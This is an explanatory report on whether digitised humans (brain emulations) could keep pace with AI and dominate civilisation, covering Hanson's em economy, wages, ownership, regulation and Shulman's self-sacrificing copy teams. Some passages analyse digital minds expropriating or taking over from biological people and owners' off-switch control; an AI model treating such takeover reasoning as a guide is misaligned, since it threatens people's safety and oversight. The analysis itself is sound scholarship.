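# Whether Digitised Humans Would Keep Pace with AI and Come to Dominate Future Civilisation

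## What digitised humans are and what keeping pace with AI means

Whole brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run the model. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. A person who lived as software would share some of AI's advantages. They could copy themselves, think faster than biology permits and perhaps edit their own mind. Since at least the 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether such people could keep up with AI built from scratch, and how much of the future they would control.

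### The four parties

Purpose-built AI is AI that engineers design or train rather than copy from a brain. Every AI system in use today is purpose-built, from chess programs to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, and uploading is the process of making one. A digitised human is a person who exists as an emulation, even if it is later modified. An augmented human is a living person who extends their abilities with implants, drugs, genetic changes or AI tools. An unaugmented human is a biological person without such extensions.

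The boundary between augmented and digitised humans is not always sharp. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, mentions "exocortices", implants that would connect to a living brain and gradually take over the work of its cortex. Someone who completed this process would become digitised gradually, with no single day on which the change happened.

Some writers also use wider terms. In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky (2021) takes the central case of a digital person to be a detailed simulation of a specific human, who reacts to virtual events just as the original would. But the term also covers minds that were not copied from a brain and may not much resemble today's humans. Digital people in this wide sense might therefore dominate future civilisation even if there were no digitised humans.

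### Building an emulation and training an AI

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record how the neurons fire while the animal or person is alive. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice under a microscope and trace which neurons connect to which. AI software does most of the tracing, and people correct it. Finally, researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), use the recordings and the wiring map to set the numbers in those equations, and run the whole network. The model also needs a robotic or virtual body to supply it with sights and sounds and carry out its movements.

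Uploading does not require anyone to know how the brain as a whole produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First* (*Extropy*, 1994), the economist Robin Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do that without understanding the program.

Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a language model starts with random parameters and predicts the next word of a text. A learning algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this across text that often comes from all over the internet. Training involves no brain, but the result can sound very much like a person, and with enough of one person's writing it can sound like that person.

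Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the causes inside it. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on a diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A chatbot in the style of a dead relative is therefore a simulation, not a digitised human, however convincing it is.

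The most important requirement in their minimum standard for keeping pace is that the model's connections change with experience, as they do in a living brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that most demonstrations so far leave this out. A model with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so a physicist copied this way could never learn anything discovered after the scan.

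Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that if a computer can reproduce the behaviour of the brain's components, it can reproduce the behaviour of the whole, which would make uploading a human possible in principle. Karnofsky knows of no current reason to think digital people impossible. The scenarios from Hanson's onward all assume that they are possible, and this report does too until it reaches the fruit-fly emulation of 2026, which provides some evidence to test the assumption. Whether an upload would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is a separate question, because a copy that merely behaved like its original could still earn wages, vote and build.

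### Copying, speed and editing

A human child needs nine months of gestation and then, by Sotala's estimate, two or three decades before it can do productive work. A copy of an emulation needs a computer to run on, and it starts with everything the original knew when it was copied. If one emulation qualifies as a tax lawyer, it can be copied to produce a thousand qualified tax lawyers the same day. Each copy then diverges from the original as their experiences differ.

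An emulation runs faster on faster hardware. Its speed-up is the number of subjective years it lives in one calendar year. Even a speed-up of 1.1 is useful, because it adds more than a month of thinking time to every year. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) imagines digital people sped up by factors of thousands or millions, or slowed down to save money.

Two things limit how much digitised humans would gain from faster computing. The first is that much of the recent growth in computing has come from adding processors side by side, and Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show why this may speed up a task less than expected. If a fraction *f* of a task can be split among *n* processors, the task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. With 95 per cent of the work divisible, a thousand processors make it less than twenty times faster. The second is that the physical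 world does not speed up. A cell culture that takes a week to grow takes nearly two subjective years for a researcher living at a hundred times normal speed.

Editing means changing how the mind itself works, and here digitised humans have a disadvantage that they do not have with copying or speed. Engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and the AI may even read its own design documents. An upload reproduces a brain that nobody designed and perhaps nobody understands. Sotala sees cruder ways to edit one, such as mimicking a drug's effect on the emulated neurons, or trying changes on thousands of copies, keeping those that do well and deleting the rest. Uploading might be feasible early because it requires so little understanding of the brain, but that lack of understanding would also make uploads hard to improve.

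Being software does not by itself settle whether digitised humans keep pace with AI. Purpose-built AI can already be copied, sped up and modified, so copying and speed would put an upload far ahead of biological people but only level with AI. Faster computers would help both, while better algorithms would help only a mind that can adopt them. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from hardware and roughly 43,000 from algorithms. An unedited upload would have gained only the hardware improvement. A planning benchmark is weak evidence about minds, but it suggests that algorithms would be the source of any gap between unedited uploads and AI.

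Augmented humans face a different limit, since at least part of their thinking still runs at the speed of living tissue. Chalmers thinks we would probably have to give up the biological core entirely to match nonbiological systems in speed and capacity. In a 1994 article, Hanson is more optimistic about augmented people, whom he calls cyborgs. He writes that they might be many times more productive than anyone unaided, but he assumes a world without human-level AI, in which the add-ons are worth much less without a human brain.

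### Using, understanding and being able

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the day after the announcement. A person can share in an advance like this in at least three ways, and can share in one way without the others.

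Anyone can use the result without understanding its proof. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without reading the Lean proof. Most people already benefit from most advances this way, as patients do from medicines whose chemistry they can't explain. Unaugmented humans could continue to benefit however far AI advanced beyond them, provided that whoever controlled the results shared them.

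Understanding the proof is a separate matter. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no readable paper came with it and that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call anything a "proof" if it gives people no insight. That seems to me too strict a definition, since the theorem is established either way, but it shows how much mathematicians care about the difference between establishing a theorem and understanding it.

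People can also come to understand an AI's proof some time after it is produced. A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and human experts did manage to understand that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a practical reason to try to understand the 372 AI-generated papers that OpenAI had released. He expects that mathematicians who grasped the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things with those ideas, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

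Speed would help here. At ten pages a day, a reader would need more than sixteen years for 60,000 pages, while a digitised human running 100 times faster would finish in two calendar months. It is less clear whether the digitised human could hold the argument together in an ordinary human memory.

Another ability is finding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to do for more than a century and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of them, Alessandro Masullo, has a separate 940-page manuscript that by his own account is far from ready. Alpöge, an augmented human in the sense used here, did find a proof, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If the tool does most of the work of finding a proof, it is doubtful that the person has the ability to find it, and this becomes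 more doubtful as the tools improve.

Keeping pace, in any of these senses, means that the gap does not continue to widen, so a single jump in ability is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that AI research output doubled every year while a digitised researcher's output stayed fixed at a hundred times the human level. AI that started at the human level would catch up in under seven years.

### Four measures of dominance

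Dominance could mean having the largest share of the population, wealth, decisions or settled space, and a group may lead on one of these while falling far behind on another. Suppose a world has ten billion biological people and a trillion emulations, all copied from the same thousand people. Emulations make up 99 per cent of the population, but biological people own 60 per cent of the wealth, which makes them on average 150 times as rich as emulations. Emulations would win every election if each had a vote, but if all copies of the same person shared one vote, they would have a thousand votes against ten billion.

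The numbers are made up, but the pattern is similar to what Hanson expected in 1994. He predicted many poor copies, and biological people who grow richer in absolute terms while their share of wealth and population falls, leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". In the same article, he warns that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. Sotala adds that individually poor copies could still control a great deal of wealth as a group if they managed to cooperate.

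Decisions are the hardest of the four to count. Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military players because of their numbers and speed, and probably to determine what life is like for biological humans. Digital minds could also gain influence through moral argument. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Purpose-built AI might make most decisions in practice without owning anything or voting, if governments and firms routinely followed its advice.

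Space settlement favours software, whether digitised humans or AI. Karnofsky observes that digital people could live anywhere computers can run, and the raw materials and energy for computers are abundant throughout the galaxy. Biological people would have to take air, water and food with them. A small group that set out early might hold more of the galaxy than a majority that stayed on Earth.

### Which comes first

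The cases differ most in whether uploads or human-level AI arrive first. Hanson supposed that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, so computers would be powerful enough to run a brain before anyone knew how to design a mind. Human labour would then stay valuable, and uploads would be the cheapest way to get more of it. If human-level AI already exists, there is much less reason to hire an upload. Hanson accepted this, and expected the upload era to end once AI of that level could run on hardware at a competitive cost.

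Current forecasts suggest that human-level AI will probably arrive before the first digitised human. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks the first human brain running on a computer is likely in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects human-level AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and considers human emulation unlikely before then. It estimates that even with help from superintelligent AI, the physical work of scanning and testing would take at least about a year.

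Karnofsky also expects AI to come first, and sees it as the route to digital people because it could speed up the neuroscience that uploading needs. A commenter on his companion essay asked what digital people would do in an economy that had relied on powerful AI for a couple of decades, and suspected that AI might by then fill many of the roles in which digital people were supposed to excel.

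## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

Robin Hanson wrote "If Uploads Come First" over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school in economics. The bioethicist James Hughes later attacked the article in a book, and the two debated it by email in 2006. Hanson explained in that debate that people who speculated about future technology usually knew physics or biology but little social science, so he had applied simple economic theory to the one scenario he thought most important. In 2016 he expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*, using "em" as his short word for an emulation.

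In both works, Hanson assumes that uploading becomes cheap before human-level AI exists. Without such AI, digitised humans have no AI of similar ability to keep pace with, and they do nearly all the work in the economy.

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that the computers, brain scans and cell models needed for uploading would probably be good enough within about a century. He expected AI to take longer, explaining in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that veteran AI researchers typically told him their own subfields had come five to ten per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

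The premise allows computers to beat people at many particular tasks, so long as output would still drop substantially if people did much less work. Under that condition, employers will pay for additional capable workers, including uploads.

### From one willing worker to subsistence wages

Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and is neutral about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch while the original kept her job, spouse and possessions. She might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether a lawyer's wage would cover its minimum standard of living. Even without savings, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware. If wages were far enough above its minimum, it could repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

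The same reasoning applies to each further copy, which adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage a little. Most uploads might reject such an offer, but Hanson argues in the Extropy article that this makes little difference, provided that the minority who accept are too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. They will keep copying themselves until the wage is close to the lowest that any of them will work for. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person.

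Copying stops once wages fall to the cost of running an emulation. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 lawyers each earn $60,000 a year, that clients' total spending on lawyers stays fixed at $60 million a year, and that an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run. The first copy earns almost $60,000 and has nearly $50,000 left after paying for its hardware. When there are 2,000 lawyers, each earns $30,000, and a new copy still has $20,000 left. At 6,000 lawyers, the wage is $10,000, which only covers the hardware, so nobody gains by making another copy. Biological lawyers who cannot live on $10,000 a year would have left the profession by then.

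The assumption that clients spend a fixed total on legal work affects only the number of lawyers. There would be more than 6,000 if lower fees led clients to spend more overall, and fewer if clients needed only a limited number of contracts. The wage would fall to $10,000 either way, because another copy costs that much. If hardware became ten times cheaper, the wage would fall to $1,000.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage in each job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training adds little to the wage when many copies share its cost. A $300,000 legal education, for example, comes to $50 each for 6,000 copies. Without a rival, a family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep its wages high, and in 1994 Hanson expected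 some families to try this.

Humans would keep jobs a little longer in occupations where no upload has any training. If the pay exceeded an upload's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning the trade, someone would lend a copy the money to learn it. Hanson names other obstacles that would slow uploads down. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so they would replace programmers before janitors. A large group of near-identical minds might also do badly in creative work. Most jobs have to be learned from colleagues, who would at first be biological humans and slower than uploads.

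When workers cost very little, employers hire more of them and buy less equipment, so Hanson expects low-paid uploads to use fewer computer aids than people do now. Employers could then hire more uploads instead of buying the AI tools that let an augmented human produce more.

### Which values spread

Few people today who are productive enough to be worth copying would accept subsistence pay. Hanson concedes that if values stayed as they are, copying would stop well before wages got that low, but he expects selection to change those values. Selection works slowly on biological people, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations and children often reject their parents' values. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories built their hardware, and each copy would start with its original's exact values. Soon most uploads would descend from the few originals most willing to work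 for low wages and most inclined to value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by favouring such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

Hanson expects selection to favour the lines of copies that earn the best long-term return on their investments, including investments in skills and leisure, so he does not think it would make uploads as poor as possible. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of wealth and population. Those who made copies just because they liked having them would grow numerous for a while, but eventually their share of both would shrink too. Pleasures that cost money would tend to disappear unless they improved work enough to pay for themselves, as a holiday might.

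Attitudes to death would also change. A new copy might be likely to run out of money and lose its hardware, but have a small chance of making a fortune. People who regard the likely outcome as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much would make many such copies, and on average their lines of copies would grow, while people who regard it as death would refuse to make any.

This indifference would save employers a lot of money. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware time as an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. In the lawyer example, that would cut the cost of a year's work from $10,000 to about $3,300. Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies, although he thinks it might be affordable to retire them to a life of leisure run very slowly, and therefore cheaply. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's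 *Book Review* (2016), describes a surgeon who sleeps for one night before being copied. Each copy operates until it tires, finishes its case, and is replaced by another copy of the same rested surgeon, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep. Shulman's teams of self-sacrificing copies take the idea further.

In a list of ten criticisms of *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks Hanson underestimates the effect of employers choosing whom to copy. Much of the book argues by analogy that emulations, being copies of people, will behave as people usually do. But if employers choose a tiny number of people to copy, Caplan asks, why wouldn't they choose the most robot-like, humble workaholics, who have almost no personal life and never complain? If they did, most of the book's detail about emulations' social lives would be wrong.

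Hanson gave a partial answer in his 1994 article. He suspected that ordinary human values were varied enough to supply willing workers without drastic modification, and he expected an upload with a million copies to try hard to be different from them. Copies of one person might therefore come to differ, but that person might still have been atypical to begin with. The stronger the selection, the less a civilisation of uploads would resemble the humanity it came from. Hanson told Hughes that it might have far more men than women, and almost no children because copying and training an adult is so much cheaper than raising a child.

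### Small bodies and a fast economy

Uploads could also differ physically from people. In 1994 Hanson assumed that running a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers K. Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems*. On those assumptions, a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could carry its own brain, run at about 260 times human speed and use about 16 watts. The speed would match the body's size, because a body about 1/260 the height of a tall adult would take each step in about 1/260 of the time if its legs moved as fast as the adult's. Hanson pictured such people glowing in the air like Tinkerbell, or living underwater to keep cool.

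The illustration shows how low a subsistence wage might go. At 260 times human speed, a subjective year takes about 34 hours, and running at 16 watts for that long uses roughly half a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents. The difficulty is removing the heat. Hanson writes that billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building given enough power and cooling, but a billion of them would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. The estimate of the brain's computing needs matters just as much, because if it were a thousand times too low, each tiny body would have to get rid of 16 kilowatts of heat.

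By the time of the book, Hanson expected most emulations to do desk jobs in virtual offices. Their hardware would stand in a few tall, hot cities, where pipes for cooling fluid would take up about half the volume. An emulation that thinks twice as fast costs about twice as much to run, so thinking faster does not in itself make work cheaper. Hanson expects the typical office worker to run about a thousand times faster than a human, so that a career fits into the time the economy takes to double. He estimates that time at one month, or about 83 subjective years at this speed.

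The one-month figure has drawn much criticism. Hanson supports it with two arguments, both of which Caplan quotes. The first is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. A third jump of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month.

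Caplan calls the printer argument superficially appealing and the historical one worthless. He argues that real growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce resources, and that wherever emulations did a crucial job badly, biological people would have to do it at their own speed. He would be amazed if an emulation economy even doubled the present growth rate. The wage argument does not depend on this dispute, because wages fall if copies are cheap to make, however quickly total output grows. But slower growth would put at risk the prosperity that Hanson promises to biological people.

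### The first few dozen uploads

Anyone could in principle upload and join this economy, but Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing upload, because employers would then have little reason to pay for a newcomer who was only as good as somebody they could already copy. It could also happen if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest uploads run very fast. If uploads run at a thousand times human speed, someone who uploads a year before an equally talented person gets a thousand extra years, rather than one, to learn trades and build a reputation.

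Hanson concludes that delaying uploading would increase inequality. If politicians held it up for twenty years, computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and faster to run. This would give them a larger lead over anyone who came later. The transition would also be more sudden, which he thinks would raise the risk of war and unrest. He therefore suggests speeding up research, if anything.

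The conclusion depends on which technology is delayed. Hanson is considering a case where uploading is delayed while computing advances. If scanning also became cheaper meanwhile, the tenth thousand people could enter the market soon after the first thousand, and one of his two conditions would no longer hold. Hanson also expects minds to wear out. In 1994 he thought uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, and he later told Gizmodo that useful careers might last several centuries. An early upload could restart from a younger backup, but the backup would lack whatever the older copy had learned since, so a thousand-year lead might be a much smaller advantage than it sounds.

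Most people, then, would not keep pace by uploading. Someone who was not among the early favourites could become an emulation, live for a very long time and think quickly, and still lose out on work to cheaper and more experienced copies of somebody else.

### Biological people as owners

Unaugmented humans lose their wages in this economy because uploading lowers the price of labour, but Hanson expects most of them to gain overall. Uploading also raises the total value of everything that can be owned, including land, company shares and loans to uploads. Suppose someone earns $60,000 from work and $10,000 from investments. If the wage disappears and the investment income rises tenfold, their total income goes from $70,000 to $100,000. Someone with the same wage but no investments would be left with no income.

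Those who own capital would grow richer while their share of total wealth shrank. If biological people began with all the world's wealth, and their holdings grew tenfold while total wealth grew a hundredfold, they would then own a tenth of it.

Hanson attaches conditions to this. Biological people must own a broad mix of assets before wages fall, the law must allow investors to lend to uploads, and uploads must compete hard enough that much of their pay goes to repaying the loans. He suggested letting people exchange fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He also predicted that many people would not bother, and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. Hughes replied that most people had little confidence they would come out ahead. Although he owned mutual funds, he felt that unaccountable elites controlled his future. He noted that billions of people lived on a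 few dollars a day and asked whether Hanson meant to give fund shares to everyone in the world, which Hughes would have welcomed. Hanson told Gizmodo that people without assets might or might not receive charity, and that charity from emulations might mainly be a chance to become one.

Caplan thinks "marginalized" is the wrong word for biological people in this position, because they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets, he argues, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company. In the comments on Econlib, a reader assumed that biological people would control the emulations, and Hanson told the reader to consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies. Ownership would give biological people a large income, but the emulations who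 ran the firms would make most of the decisions, and they would have a thousand subjective days to think in each calendar day.

How long biological people could keep the income is also uncertain. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review in Scientific American, calls Hanson too optimistic, arguing that minds so much faster and more capable would work out how to take everything. Without welfare from the uploads, biological people would die out. Hanson compares biological people to retirees. Workers today could seize retirees' property but do not, partly because their parents and friends are among the retired and partly because doing so would shake the laws and financial institutions that workers also depend on. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to retire one day and emulations do not expect to become biological.

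Caplan uses arithmetic to attack the comparison. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance would be around 40 per cent per human year. His figure implies about a hundred generations a year. With 25-year generations and a thousandfold speed-up, there would be only forty, and the chance would be about 18 per cent in one year but still about 86 per cent over ten. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the risk is the same in every generation. Property rights that had lasted for thousands of subjective years might be very secure by then, or the emulations might have come to regard them as absurd. Nobody has experience of such an arrangement to judge by.

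Hanson's own advice for keeping the peace would be hard to follow in the world he describes. In 1994 he observed that violence is rare between groups that live mixed together, such as tall and short people, and more common between groups separated by geography or culture. He therefore advised societies to integrate uploads as fully as possible, with shared workplaces and institutions. In the book, however, biological people live far from the cities of the emulations, and the speed gap would separate them even more. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would wait nearly seventeen subjective hours for a reply that took a human one minute. Humans and emulations might still share banks and courts, but the friendships Hanson counted on would be hard to keep up.

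Caplan does not expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would have selected emulations for docility. If he is right, biological people are safe, and emulations make up most of the population without dominating civilisation. If emulations are as ambitious and resentful as ordinary people, they might come to dominate it, and their owners would have good reason to worry.

### Whether laws could keep wages up

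Hughes objected mainly on political grounds. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in the debate he described it as radical Social Darwinism, in which competition removes every upload who might want a union or a minimum wage. He thought governments should limit the copying of uploads, redistribute wealth and provide a basic income. They could also require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment. If the economy began doubling every few weeks, he wanted strong regulation to slow it.

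Hanson replied that he was forecasting, not recommending. Economists usually begin with a model with little regulation, because it is the simplest, and then add policies to see what changes. He was open to regulation, but he thought any law that raised upload wages very much would do so by preventing most uploads from existing. He considered that a loss, since he regards creating lives worth living as good. Hughes did not consider it a loss, because in his view only people who already exist have rights.

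They also disagreed about who the poor would be. Hughes was content to describe redistribution as "rich to poor". Hanson pointed out that a single copy might own almost nothing while its million-member family was rich, and that biological people would have far higher incomes than uploads but also far higher living costs. If each copy were counted separately, a tax on uploads to support displaced biological workers would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes agreed that the problem was serious but said he could favour a roughly equal society without having solved it.

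Hanson had the better argument on enforcement. Suppose that an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year in wages, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, a government would have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. Every other government would have to do the same, since a single territory without the rule would attract the business. Hanson doubted that regulation could hold wages above ten times their natural level. Hughes thought that cheaper surveillance might make enforcement affordable, but he agreed that it would require global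 governance.

In his closing remarks, Hughes accepted that Hanson's purpose was mainly academic. He recommended an essay by Nick Bostrom as a more careful response. In it, Bostrom considers uploads that replace their own faculties with bought software and asks what kind of world order could prevent this.

### What happens if AI comes first

Hanson said the upload era would end if human-level AI became available at a competitive cost, or if people understood the brain well enough to modify minds substantially, for instance by merging copies. He found it particularly hard to say anything about what would follow. The era might be short in calendar time but feel long to the uploads, since two years at a thousand times human speed is two thousand subjective years.

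Alexander was sceptical that anyone could forecast a whole society in such detail. Hanson had cited a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as a successful long-range forecast, but Alexander counted only eight of its 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Hanson at first gave his book at least a 5 per cent chance of being a useful guide, and at least 30 per cent if his key assumptions held.

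In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised the 5 per cent to 80. He argued that emulations would matter even if other software had already taken over most mental work. Software has been gaining on people partly because computers improve every year and brains do not. Once brains can run on computers, that advantage disappears, and emulations should win back many jobs that people had lost to machines. Mental work is also very varied, and old technologies tend to survive where conditions vary. People still walk and build with wood, for example. He thought his scenario would remain relevant even if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income. The forecast applies only from the time an emulation costs as little as the median human worker.

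The argument relied on AI improving gradually, through many separate tools. Hanson thought it crazy to expect one team to find a few insights and quickly build a system that outdid everyone at almost everything. When the language model GPT-3 was in the news, Hanson still guessed, in an article for The Blaze, that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human-level intelligence first.

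Hanson is still involved in the subject, although AI is now well ahead. His talk at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico, *The Age of EM* (2026), took its title from his book. Eon Systems, the company behind the 2026 fruit-fly emulation, lists him as an adviser. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), when Eon announced that it had uploaded a fly, Hanson reposted a comment by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who had advised the company not to make that claim without very good evidence.

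Hanson's forecast has held up better on competition than on the rest, as no single team has taken a commanding lead in AI and several companies have models of similar ability. But his estimate of two to four centuries looks badly wrong after Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Contrary to his forecast, progress also did not come mainly from a separate tool for each kind of task. The same language models now draft contracts, write programs and prove theorems, which leaves fewer niches in which an old technology could survive.

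If AI can do a lawyer's work for $2,000 a year, no client will pay an emulation more than that, even though the emulation costs $10,000 to run. Economists often point out that a worker who is worse than a rival at everything can still earn a living by doing whatever the rival has least time for. This works for biological people because their brains have no other use, but an emulation runs on a computer that its owner could rent to an AI instead. The emulation therefore has to earn at least as much per hour of computing as the AI would. Equal access to hardware, which Hanson expected to rescue emulations, would help only in jobs where a copied brain is still the better program.

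## Shulman's teams of self-sacrificing copies

Hanson expected short-lived copies to do most of the work in his economy, but he pictured them as individuals who make contracts with one another. Carl Shulman was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, when he wrote *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper argues that closely knit groups of copies would do better. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. Its members are related emulations who accept deletion for aims they all share. He thinks superorganisms could come to make up most of the emulation population.

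The idea grew out of an earlier disagreement with Hanson. In November 2008 Shulman wrote a blog post about "evicting" emulations when slightly better models made them obsolete. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* summarises the post as arguing that the evicted would resent this and could be very dangerous if they were smarter, faster and more united than biological people. Hanson replied that poor societies have often accepted death on a large scale, and that owners could fit the hardware with a remote off-switch or have other copies of the same person shut the emulation down. Shulman thought that if owners had that much control over emulations, somebody could use the same control to take over the world. Members of a superorganism would need less control because they agree to be replaced.

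### Fresh copies for every task

Members of a superorganism would work like the rested surgeon in Alexander's example, with a fresh copy for each short task. An emulation could save its state regularly, work out later when it had been most productive, and copy itself from that point. For a longer job, a lawyer might spend a week reading the papers in a case, save her state, and then make fifty copies who each draft one document with the papers fresh in their minds.

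Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, though Hanson notes in *The Age of Em* that short-lived copies lose the chance to learn from their work. The gain comes only once, because a worker who is always at their best cannot be improved further by rest. If AI output doubled every year, a threefold gain would equal about nineteen months of AI growth.

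### Experiments that build on each other

Shulman expects more from experiments on copies. A superorganism could use different methods to teach a trade to thousands or millions of copies of one member, test them all, and use the best performer as the template for the next generation. It could also edit the emulation software by the kind of trial and error that Sotala suggests. Most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

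These gains can accumulate, so they matter far more for keeping pace with AI. If each round raised productivity by 2 per cent, 56 rounds would triple it and 200 rounds would raise it about fiftyfold. At a thousand times human speed, a round of one subjective year would take less than nine hours, and 200 rounds would take about ten weeks.

It is doubtful whether the gains would continue. Adding many more copies raises the best score only modestly. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand copies will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread), and the best of a million only about 4.9. If half the variation in scores is luck, half of that advantage will disappear on the next test.

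Evolution may also have used up the easy improvements. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) cites "Algernon's law", which holds that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably does nothing for reproduction or harms it. An easy boost to intelligence should therefore have a drawback, but that drawback may not matter for an emulation. For example, a larger cortex that used twice the energy would seriously burden a forager, but an emulation could run one with a modest electricity bill.

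In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part upsets others. She points out that evolution improved it anyway by trying variations, and that emulations could do the same. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks. Some people still function after surgeons remove half of their brain, which shows that brains tolerate drastic changes, but tolerating damage is much easier than getting smarter. Nobody has tried such changes on an emulation, so there could be five useful rounds of them or two hundred.

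### How selection for ability changes values

In online discussions of AI risk, some people have extended Shulman's experiments by suggesting that an upload could run an evolutionary algorithm on itself. It would make many copies with random changes, keep those that scored highest on tests of general intelligence, and repeat the process. This would not require anyone to understand why the selected copies were smarter, so nobody would know what else had changed in them.

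Repeatedly selecting copies only for ability could greatly change their values, even if the two are weakly linked. Suppose that, among the altered copies, each extra standard deviation of ability goes with a fifth of a standard deviation less compassion. Picking a copy three standard deviations above average in ability would lower compassion by 0.6 of a standard deviation. After five such rounds, the typical copy would be less compassionate than about 99.9 per cent of the copies in the first round.

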